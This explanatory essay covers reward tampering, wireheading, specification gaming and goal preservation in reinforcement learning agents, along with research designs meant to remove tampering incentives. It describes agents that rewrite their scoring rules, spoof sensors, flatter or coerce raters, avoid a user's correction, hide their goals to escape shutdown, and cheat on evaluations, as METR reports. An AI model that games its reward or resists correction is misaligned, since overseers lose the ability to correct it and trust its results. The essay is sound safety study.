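# What motivates a reinforcement learning agent that cannot change its reward or end its own operation

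## Reward, value and the ways an agent can interfere with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play games, make robots walk or choose what a website shows its users. The designer specifies the reward and leaves the agent to find the behaviour. This works only as long as the behaviour that earns high reward also accomplishes the designer's task, and a capable agent may find a way to raise the reward that is unrelated to the task.

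Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess-playing agent that can replace its own scoring rule. The agent types its moves into a text interface as strings such as "Knight F3". It receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its scoring rule initially just returns this reward. The designer expects the agent to look for good moves, but because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the scoring rule with one that always returns 1, regardless of the game. An agent that types this command gets the highest possible score from then on and only has to prevent anyone from restoring the old rule.

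If the command is deleted and the agent also has no way of shutting itself down, what it pursues depends largely on what "cannot change its reward" rules out. When Everitt and colleagues leave the agent only one scoring rule to choose from, their model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent earns its reward by its moves and so would naturally try to win at chess. But they also point out that an agent can leave its scoring rule alone and still alter the chessboard program, so that the program gives reward for games the agent has not won.

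### From reward to value

The standard account is in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Often the agent gets only an observation, which is a partial view of the state, such as a camera image of a room. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state.

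A good policy has to look past the next reward, since a move that pays nothing now may set up a win later. Sutton and Barto therefore have the agent maximise the expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. When $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts toward the agent's objective, and later rewards count more as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

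Suppose a win gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the agent gives checkmate on its third move from now, its return from that game is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If it could win on every third move forever, its return would be about 3. The command gives a reward of 1 on every move, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the most any policy can get on this scale and more than the agent could get by playing chess, however well it played.

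The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy, and the value of an action is defined similarly. Value and reward can differ, as an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square always pays 10 but puts the agent close to the edge, so with $\gamma$ at 0.9 that square is worth only 8.8. Leaving another pays 5 and puts the agent in a better position, so that square is worth 5.3. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and pays nothing, so its value is zero.

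Agents seldom know these values exactly, so they use estimates. The simplest method is to average the returns that have followed each state. With enough visits, the average converges on the true value. Many agents then choose the action with the highest estimate. Reward therefore influences behaviour indirectly, through predictions shaped by past rewards.

### Where the reward comes from

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They also place the computation of the reward in the environment. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but they reason that it must not be able to change the reward at will, because the reward defines the task. The basic theory therefore assumes an agent that cannot rewrite its reward.

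Real machines may not satisfy the assumption. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even something as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with that hardware. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of the system that an agent can interfere with. One is the implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, which may or may not match the reward function the designers intended. Another is the sensors that supply that program with information. Often there is also some way for people to correct or retrain the program. Interfering with any of these is reward tampering.

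Reward function tampering means changing the program that computes the reward, or changing its output, as the chess command does. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves makes the machine run arbitrary code, which a capable agent could use to set its own score.

In input tampering the program stays as it was and receives false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. By exploiting the bug the car can appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. (Older work calls this the delusion box problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent controls everything it observes.)

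Feedback tampering is possible because good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so designers often train them on human judgements instead. An agent can tamper by influencing the people who judge, which changes what the function will reward later, or by avoiding them. In a small grid environment that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. The function is corrected if the agent passes a square where the user stands. Walking around that square counts as tampering, even though the agent has not altered anything, because the designers assumed that the correction would happen. The closest to a real-world case is the hypothesis that social media recommendation algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more "likes". If this is true, and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, then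 deployed systems already tamper with their reward.

An agent that games its reward doesn't tamper with any of this machinery. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which describes training an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored highly while losing every race. It earned those points under the reward function exactly as written, without altering any program or fooling any sensor.

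DeepMind (2020) calls behaviour like this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and had collected around 60 examples by then. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the idea as an agent optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward function and performing poorly according to the true one. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy return can never decrease the expected true return.

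For some purposes the route to the unearned reward doesn't matter. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), put all the routes under one definition. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which reflects what the designers intended, and an observed reward $\hat R(s)$, which is what the agent receives. A corruption function $C$ turns the one into the other:

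$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The reward is uncorrupted in states where $C$ returns the true reward unchanged. Their example of corruption is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that $C$ maps every true reward in that state to the maximum, 1. When the boat follows its loop, the true reward is 0 but the observed reward is high, so gaming also counts as corruption, as does hijacking the reward channel.

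The agent sees only the observed reward, so it can't tell which rewards are corrupt. The robot might suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward could be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret (the true reward it forgoes compared with the best policy in hindsight) is at least half that of the worst policy. To avoid this, the agent needs outside information about which rewards to trust.

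### Two cases near the line

Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by the relation between the features of the world that matter for the task and the information that reaches the reward function. A car tampers with its input when it exploits a broken GPS receiver that feeds its reward function a false position. A robot that holds a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera is also tampering, even though the camera and the program that counts the mess in the image both work correctly, because a tidy image no longer indicates a tidy room. The view changes whenever a robot turns its head, so they allow for ordinary variation and call it tampering only when the agent pushes the relation outside its intended range.

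That deals with the photograph, but other cases are less clear. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. A robot that faced a clean wall all day would also see no messes, but it would only be turning its head. Whether this is tampering or gaming depends on what range of movement the designers had in mind, and they may never have thought about it. Everitt and colleagues don't fully separate the two either. They introduce reward tampering as something that excludes gaming, but later describe input tampering as a type of gaming in which a doctored input fools the reward function.

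Flattering a human rater is harder still, because the answer depends on where the human sits in the process. Suppose the ratings are all in, and the designers have fitted a reward function to them that happens to overpay compliments. An assistant trained against that function will flatter, and this is gaming: the function is fixed and pays for the wrong thing. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post that sorts out competing uses of that phrase, lists nearly this case, a model trained against a preference model "more partial to sycophancy than developers intended". (A preference model is a reward function fitted to human judgements.)

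If the ratings are still coming in, flattery can change what the function will reward later. This is feedback tampering if the agent has shifted the rater's standards. A rater who has always liked compliments and marks them up as usual is expressing a real preference, even if the designers don't welcome it, and the agent has only exploited that preference. A workable test is whether the rater would have given the same answer the same mark before the agent began to influence them.

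Sometimes the rater's mark is itself the reward, with no program in between. The rater then acts as the reward function, so misleading them about what an answer does is input tampering, while bribing or threatening them is closer to rewriting the reward function's code. Amodei and colleagues find this arrangement particularly worrying because it gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm a person.

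### Wireheading

The extreme case is usually called "wireheading", after experiments that put an electrode in a rat's brain. These go back to Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to Thompson's (1999) memoir *James Olds*, Olds was testing an electrode at McGill University when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last received a shock. The electrode had missed its target. Soon the experimenters could use small shocks to lead the rat almost anywhere in its box. They kept it without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends and stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to run to that point and stopped there every time, without going on to the food. The first rat to get a lever pressed it about once every five seconds, and when the experimenters cut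 the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

The evidence on rats that stimulated their own brains is more mixed than in retellings such as Everitt and colleagues' (2021), where the rats get addicted and forget to eat and sleep. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates as high as 7,000 presses an hour from the most effective site, and rats that endured more painful foot shocks for the stimulation than hungry rats would for food. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But rats with electrodes in the telencephalon, further forward in the brain, had enough after a while. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour in daily one-hour sessions, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

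The rats have another limitation as a model of what an AI system might do. Experimenters implanted the electrode, and each rat learned what the pedal did by stepping on it. No rat worked out from an understanding of its own brain that an electrode would be good to have. The worry about capable agents is usually that they would reason this way about their own reward and then interfere with it.

Writers on AI adopted the word "wireheading" without agreeing on what it covers, and their definitions classify the chess command and the car with the spoofed GPS differently. Everitt and colleagues (2016) used it for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and explicitly distinguished it from self-modification. By that definition, the car is wireheading and the chess player isn't. Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply the word to tampering with the reward program or its output,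 which reverses both classifications. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online forum post, reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, such as overwriting the memory register that holds the number, so neither case counts. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for any manipulation of the measurement process, including how rewards are computed or observed, so both cases count.

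*What is wireheading* also mentions thought experiments in which an AI told to make people happy "wireheads" the people themselves, for instance by pumping them full of heroin. This is a different problem from an agent interfering with its own reward. For that, "reward tampering" is the safer general term, with "wireheading" kept for direct control of the reward signal. The boat in the lagoon is not wireheading in any of these senses, and it needs a different remedy. A better reward function would fix the boat race, but it would not help against an agent that can replace whatever function it is given.

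### Reward maximisers and trained agents

Much of the theory of tampering concerns an agent that pursues reward by definition. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues define an "RL agent" as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. Such an agent, a reward maximiser, picks the action with the highest expected return. If it knows about the chess command and judges the future by the score it will then receive, it will type the command because 10 is more than 3. This is true however the agent was built or trained.

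A trained agent is an actual system, usually a neural network, whose internal settings a training procedure has adjusted in response to past rewards. Whether the agent pursues reward depends on what the training produced, so it can't be settled by definition. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* similarly warns that changing the reward function is not the same as changing the agent's ultimate goal.

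METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found models cheating on its tests. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR cautions that the model receives no reward for its score on the evaluation. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did raise the reward, and continued to do so in the evaluation.

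In simple enough settings the two kinds of agent converge. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that Q-learning, a standard method, approaches reward-maximising behaviour in the limit when it keeps a separate value estimate for every action in every state. If a chess program of this sort can try every string the interface accepts an unlimited number of times, and the command raises the number it learns from, it will end up typing the command. A program that never typed the command in training has no experience of the reward it produces, and might go on playing chess even when the command is visible to it. Researchers disagree about which of these two programs a highly capable trained system would resemble.

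## Being unable to change the reward and having no reason to

The designers can stop the chess agent from typing the command by fixing the interface so that the command no longer works, or by building an agent that gains nothing from typing it. Both agents would play chess and leave their scoring rules alone, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But if the fix turns out to have a flaw, only the agent that gains from typing the command will exploit it.

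Most of the formal work on this difference is about ideal agents, and leaves open whether any training procedure produces them.

### Instrumental goals

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues define an event as an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the reward the agent observes. Replacing the scoring rule meets both conditions for the chess agent. A power cut at the opponent's house might also increase the reward, if the rules treat it as a forfeit, but it isn't an instrumental goal for an agent that can't cause one. The definition doesn't require the agent to have noticed the opportunity. They expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, and they don't guess whether acting on them requires advanced causal reasoning.

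They draw a causal influence diagram to work out which events qualify. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else that matters, such as the position on the board. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it chooses. If the agent can influence its reward function, the diagram contains two kinds of route from an early action to a later reward. One goes through the state of the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn its reward, and the other goes through the reward function.

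In a causal diagram, effects travel only along the arrows. If no path from an action to a reward passes through the reward function, the agent can't raise its reward by changing that function, so tampering with it is not an instrumental goal. A designer can remove the arrows from the actions to the function, so that the agent can't tamper, or the arrows from the altered function to the quantity the agent maximises, so that it can tamper but gains nothing by it.

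The reverse inference fails because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. Suppose the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The diagram still has a route through the reward function, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. This is why Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. Showing that a particular agent does have this goal requires finding its best policy from the actual rewards and probabilities.

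Their rocks-and-diamonds grid is small enough for that. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each $\theta$ is a setting of either +1 or −1. At the start the settings wrongly favour rocks, and stepping on the user's square resets them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two more squares hold the settings, and the agent flips a setting by stepping on its square. The grid has two rocks and one diamond, so the correction reduces the reward the agent can collect. An agent that maximises its observed reward will get both settings to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

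### Four reasons for leaving the reward alone

An agent that never changes its reward function may be unable to. It may be able to without knowing it, as when nobody has yet found the bug in the chess interface. It may know about the bug, but exploiting it may take too many resources. Or the change may bring no benefit by the standard the agent uses to choose its actions.

In the chess example, whether the agent should search for the command can depend on how long the search takes. Playing well was worth about 3 to the agent and the command was worth 10. If the agent has to search for $n$ moves and wins nothing in the meantime, the command is worth only $10 \times 0.9^n$ at the start of the search. With twelve moves of searching this comes to 2.8, slightly less than the value of playing chess, so the agent keeps playing. By the same standard, an agent that needs only five moves can expect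 5.9 and should start searching at once.

As an agent becomes more capable, therefore, the only safeguard that lasts is its having nothing to gain from tampering. A stronger agent can reach machines that a weaker one couldn't, find bugs that a weaker one missed, and exploit them with less effort. Everitt and colleagues don't expect defences such as isolating or encrypting the reward process to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. They wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, which was reassuring only while it remained true. Extra ability to tamper is of no use to an agent that gains nothing from tampering. Everitt and colleagues look for designs of this kind, which they describe as "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability".

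### Which rule judges the future

"No benefit by the agent's own standard" is ambiguous when the agent can replace the standard, because it could judge a new scoring rule by the old rule or by the new one. It must also assume something about how it will behave after the change. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues show that whether the agent has a reason to rewrite its rule depends on these two choices.

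Their model gives the agent as much freedom as possible. Each action consists of a move in the world plus a choice of scoring rule for the next step, so the agent can make any modification at any time without giving up a move. This overestimates what real agents can do, and deliberately so: if an agent with unlimited access to its own rule leaves the rule alone, an agent with less access will too. All of the agents they compare maximise an expected discounted sum of scores,

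$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u$ is a scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. The agents differ in which $u$ they use and in how they predict $h_k$.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by whatever rule will be in force at the time. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can always do best by installing a rule that returns 1 for everything. The discounted sum of its scores cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the new rule reaches exactly that from any starting point, whatever moves the agent makes. The agent can therefore play terrible chess from then on without lowering its total. The same result holds for a variant that correctly predicts how the change will alter its later behaviour, because the new rule gives that behaviour the maximum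 score too.

An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present rule, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its moves. In the chess example, it expects a return of about 3 whether or not it types the command. For this agent, two policies with the same moves but different self-modifications provably always have the same value. The agent is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may modify itself by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues think agents are typically like this when their designers have treated the agent as separate from the world and unaffected by its own actions.

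A *realistic* agent also judges by its present rule, but it expects its modified self to choose its later moves. It predicts that a future self with a constant score of 1 would have no reason to win at chess. By the present rule, typing the command would lower its return from 3, so the agent doesn't type it.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent does well by its original rule, since this is what it maximises. Their theorem shows that the agent's later selves also do well by that rule. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers switching to a policy that would act worse by the original rule after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, switching has a strictly lower expected return than taking the same action and keeping its current policy, so an optimal agent won't switch. The same argument applies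 at every later step, so it covers the agent's whole life. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code, and may adopt policies that would act badly in situations that never come up.

An earlier proposition by Hibbard (2012) established only that an optimal agent *could* refrain from modifying itself. This is also true of the ignorant agent, so the result is not very reassuring.

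This theorem has conditions that real systems may not meet. The agent has to know which of its actions modify it, and neither its scoring rules nor its predictions about the world may depend on the modifications. It also has to choose perfectly, which is the most delicate condition. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but lets the agent make errors of a limited size $\epsilon$. If the agent always picks the action it judges best but its scoring rule is slightly wrong, it can lose at most about $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, however long it runs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.2 out of a possible 10. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the environment can lose more, up to about 1.65 with the same numbers, but this loss doesn't grow over time either.

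If the agent sometimes picks an action that is slightly worse than the best one, the worst-case loss after $t$ steps is

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With the same numbers, this reaches 10, the full amount, at step 67. Because of discounting, a disaster 66 steps away counts about a thousand times less than it will when it arrives, so a modification that causes it can seem like a negligible error today. Tětek and colleagues say that these are worst cases and that not every such agent would decline like this. Still, an agent with no reason to tamper may ruin itself through careless choices, and a greater ability to modify itself makes this easier.

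### Goal preservation

The realistic agent formalises an argument that Omohundro made in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates it as the claim that an efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, would develop certain subgoals without anyone programming them in, including protecting that main goal from change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that wants to maximise paperclip production and considers whether to take up ecosystem preservation instead. It compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps the one it has, and it needs no attachment to that goal beyond wanting paperclips.

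An agent has reason to preserve its goal only if it judges the new goal by the old one and foresees what it would do under the new one. The hedonistic agent fails the first condition and the ignorant agent fails the second, so neither preserves its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser will want to stop others from tampering with its goals "by default". Gallow's analysis of agents with randomly selected desires is more cautious still. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it finds a bias toward preserving those desires, but no guarantee that agents will preserve them.

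Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, think the argument fails even for agents that look ahead. People are instrumentally rational when they adopt suitable means to their ends (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). So if giving up a goal is irrational, there should be a moment when the agent has the goal but fails to take the means it requires. Southan and colleagues argue that there is no such moment, because once the agent has dropped the goal, rationality doesn't require it to take any means to that goal.

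A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong, applies this to a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she'll lose the goal overnight and never finish. Southan and colleagues would not consider it irrational for her to leave the button alone, since she paints while she has the goal and stops only after losing it. The commenter argues that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

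Southan and colleagues foresaw this objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational to deprive oneself now of something one will need later, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails to achieve it. The critic replies that what makes somebody irrational is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not failing to achieve it, and Marian fails to take those means while she still has the goal.

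Another commenter put the dispute into symbols. Let $V_t$ be what the agent values at time $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises the expected sum of $V_{t_0}(s_t)$, which scores every later state by its values at the start, will protect those values. An agent that maximises the expected sum of $V_t(s_t)$, which is the hedonistic agent again, would like to switch immediately to values that are very easy to satisfy. Southan accepts neither description. Southan claims only that giving up a goal doesn't dissatisfy the agent, not that it satisfies it. Southan also grants that keeping a goal is usually rational, and that AI systems may protect their goals for other reasons.

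The critic seems to have the stronger argument, but for agents that maximise a return it hardly matters who is right. Southan's example in the comments is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody presents her with some. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. Southan doesn't count this as a failure, since eating cake was no longer her goal by Tuesday, but it isn't a success either. Even by Southan's way of counting, an agent that adds up successes gets a higher total by keeping the goal, so it will keep it whether or not philosophers would call dropping it irrational. If the timing problem is real, it undermines the broader claim that any rational agent would protect its goals.

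### Letting the user correct the reward function

Goal preservation is desirable only when the goal is right. If the designers got the initial rule wrong and want to fix it, a realistic agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with agents that learn their scoring rule over time, because a realistic agent may modify itself so that it stops learning.

A more flexible design goes back to Schmidhuber's 2007 description of the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. The agent simulates possible futures and judges them by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, a standard agent maximises the expected sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so it can gain by changing $\Theta_t$. A current-RF agent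 at time $k$ maximises the expected sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, in which later reward functions don't appear.

The agent would still do better by its own standard if $\Theta_k$ gave more reward. But $\Theta_k$ was set before the agent chose its action, so no action can affect it. This is still an inability, but one that more capability can't remove.

A current-RF agent may change its plans whenever its reward function changes. In the grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Decision theorists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this inconsistency into account when they plan ("TI-considering") from agents that don't ("TI-ignoring").

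A TI-considering agent is the same as the realistic agent. It predicts that a future self with a different reward function would work toward something else, so it has a reason to keep the function unchanged. In the grid, it tampers by avoiding the user, leaves alone the squares that hold the settings, and gathers rocks.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It heads for the rocks by the direct route, where the user is standing. It has no reason to take a detour, so it walks over the user's square, which changes its reward function. From then on it gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted. It doesn't visit the setting squares, because they don't affect anything it is rewarded for at the time.

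The TI-ignoring agent resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, but the indifference to reward changes that was dangerous there is useful here, because the agent won't stop its designers from changing its reward function. It also won't protect the function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs to whoever knows whether preventing accidents or allowing designers to make changes matters more. They also suggest that variants of SARSA may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring.

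Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may want to change it to influence them, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. A LessWrong commenter describes a paperclip maximiser that changes its goal because people would switch it off if they found out what it was maximising. Both results also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function will be at the time. The result for the TI-considering agent further requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

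In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a version of the grid that borrows a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words on the grid specify what earns reward, and the agent can push them. At the start the words correctly specify that diamonds earn reward, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and for diamonds in the goal area, and maximised whichever one the words specified at the time. It didn't tamper, and it earned less reward than the standard agent but was much better at collecting diamonds. This is a small demonstration in a world built for the purpose, and the agent also had a readable description of its own reward function, which standard agents lack. Everitt and colleagues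 expect that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could adopt the change fairly easily, and that the rest may have more trouble.

### Learning what to reward without steering the lesson

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. It will wall in the diamonds to reach a rock, even if the user is about to say that diamonds are what count. An agent that expects to learn more about its task should be more careful. The difficulty is letting it anticipate what the user will say without giving it a reason to influence what the user says.

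*Direct learning* does this by treating the intended reward function as fixed but unknown to the agent. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever the user does or says as evidence about it. The agent can tamper with this evidence but not with the intended function, because that function is simply what the user wants. The evidence affects the agent's reward only by informing its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that under these conditions the agent's only possible reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. Their result requires versions of the earlier assumptions, for instance that the evidence is informative about nothing except the intended reward. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's square as soon as it can. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would disregard what it heard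 there.

Wanting more information is mostly a good thing in an agent, but Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. Direct learning also depends heavily on the designers' account of how a user's behaviour reflects what the user wants. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't check this account against experience. A common choice is to assume that users act more or less rationally toward their goal, but this assumption fails for data that the agent has interfered with. If the account is bad enough, the agent may mistake a valid correction for noise and ignore it.

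The other approach uses a *counterfactual* reward function. The designers write down a simple, safe policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it *would* have ended up with if it had followed that policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user's square works, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without visiting the user. Its actual actions don't change what would have happened under the safe policy. The designers don't have to model the user's psychology, since the agent can learn from experience how updates come about. But the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy, and both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes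 to the learning process itself, so that the user can switch the learning off if it goes wrong.

They describe both approaches as *uninfluenceable*, a term from Armstrong and others, which they take to mean that the expected output of the learning process is the same whatever the agent does. Requiring this only of the expected output may be too weak. Suppose the user will toss a coin to choose between rocks and diamonds, and the agent decides which face stands for which. The chance of rocks is one half either way, so the agent's decision has no effect on average, but switching the faces reverses the outcome of every toss. An agent that saw how the coin landed before assigning the faces could choose its own reward function. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that Armstrong calls a process "unriggable" if the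 agent has no average effect on it, and "uninfluenceable" if the agent has no effect in any individual case. Both of the designs above aim at the stricter condition, since they tie the reward to something the agent already cannot affect.

### False inputs

None of this stops an agent from tampering with its input, for instance by taping a photograph over its camera.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) have the agent treat its reward as evidence about an unknown true scoring rule. They prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent values every action just as a reward maximiser does, because it takes a sensor stuck at the maximum as evidence that the world is in an excellent state. They therefore let the agent take an action only if two predictions of its next reward agree, one based on what it knows about the world and its sensors,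 and the other on its beliefs about the true scoring rule.

Suppose a chess agent can receive three possible rewards and doesn't yet know which positions are good. Based on its beliefs about the scoring rule, it gives the top reward a probability of one third in any position. It also knows that a doctored sensor will show the top reward almost every time. Because these predictions disagree, the agent cannot choose to doctor the sensor, even though nobody has told it that this counts as tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the remaining actions, the agent maximises the expected true score of the state rather than the evidence of that score. Their proof covers only a single action and a single reward, and they leave open how to give an agent two sets of beliefs that reliably agree when nothing is wrong.

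The later paper by Everitt and colleagues has a version of the grid for this problem. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the agent goes. The best policy for a standard agent is to cover all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

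One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. If any fixed policy reliably accomplishes the task, then some reward function of this kind rewards the agent only for following that policy. In this grid, it would reward moving one step up, one step right and then standing still. This solves the problem in principle, but anyone who could write such a reward function could program the moves directly.

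Hibbard's 2012 proposal is more practical. It computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that plans ahead needs a model to predict what it will see, and it keeps a running summary of what it has learned. In the grid, the agent can also remove the fake diamonds, which brings the real ones back into view. To predict this, the model has to keep track of where the real diamonds are even while fakes fill the view. A reward function based on this summary can therefore give reward only for real diamonds.

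The agent could instead try to tamper with its model. A TI-considering agent may have a reason to preserve the model, and so to resist further training, because the reward function might misread the beliefs of a retrained model. For example, one model might store 90 per cent confidence as (0.9, 0.1) and another might store it as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Someone must still write a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when those beliefs are the internal state of a neural network. If the function misreads some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting itself into those belief states.

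## How the option of ending its own operation changes what an agent pursues

Suppose the chess interface has another bug, a command that shuts the program down for good. The agent from the earlier examples doesn't use it, because playing is worth about 3 and shutting down is worth 0. Then the designers, hoping for quicker wins, subtract 1 from every reward, so that an ordinary move earns −1 and a winning move earns 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this lowers the value of playing forever by 10, to about −7. Shutting down is still worth 0, so the agent shuts down.

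A win is still better than an ordinary move by the same amount as before. The only change is in how they compare with stopping, which makes no difference to an agent that can't stop.

### Adding a constant to every reward

For an agent that operates forever, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

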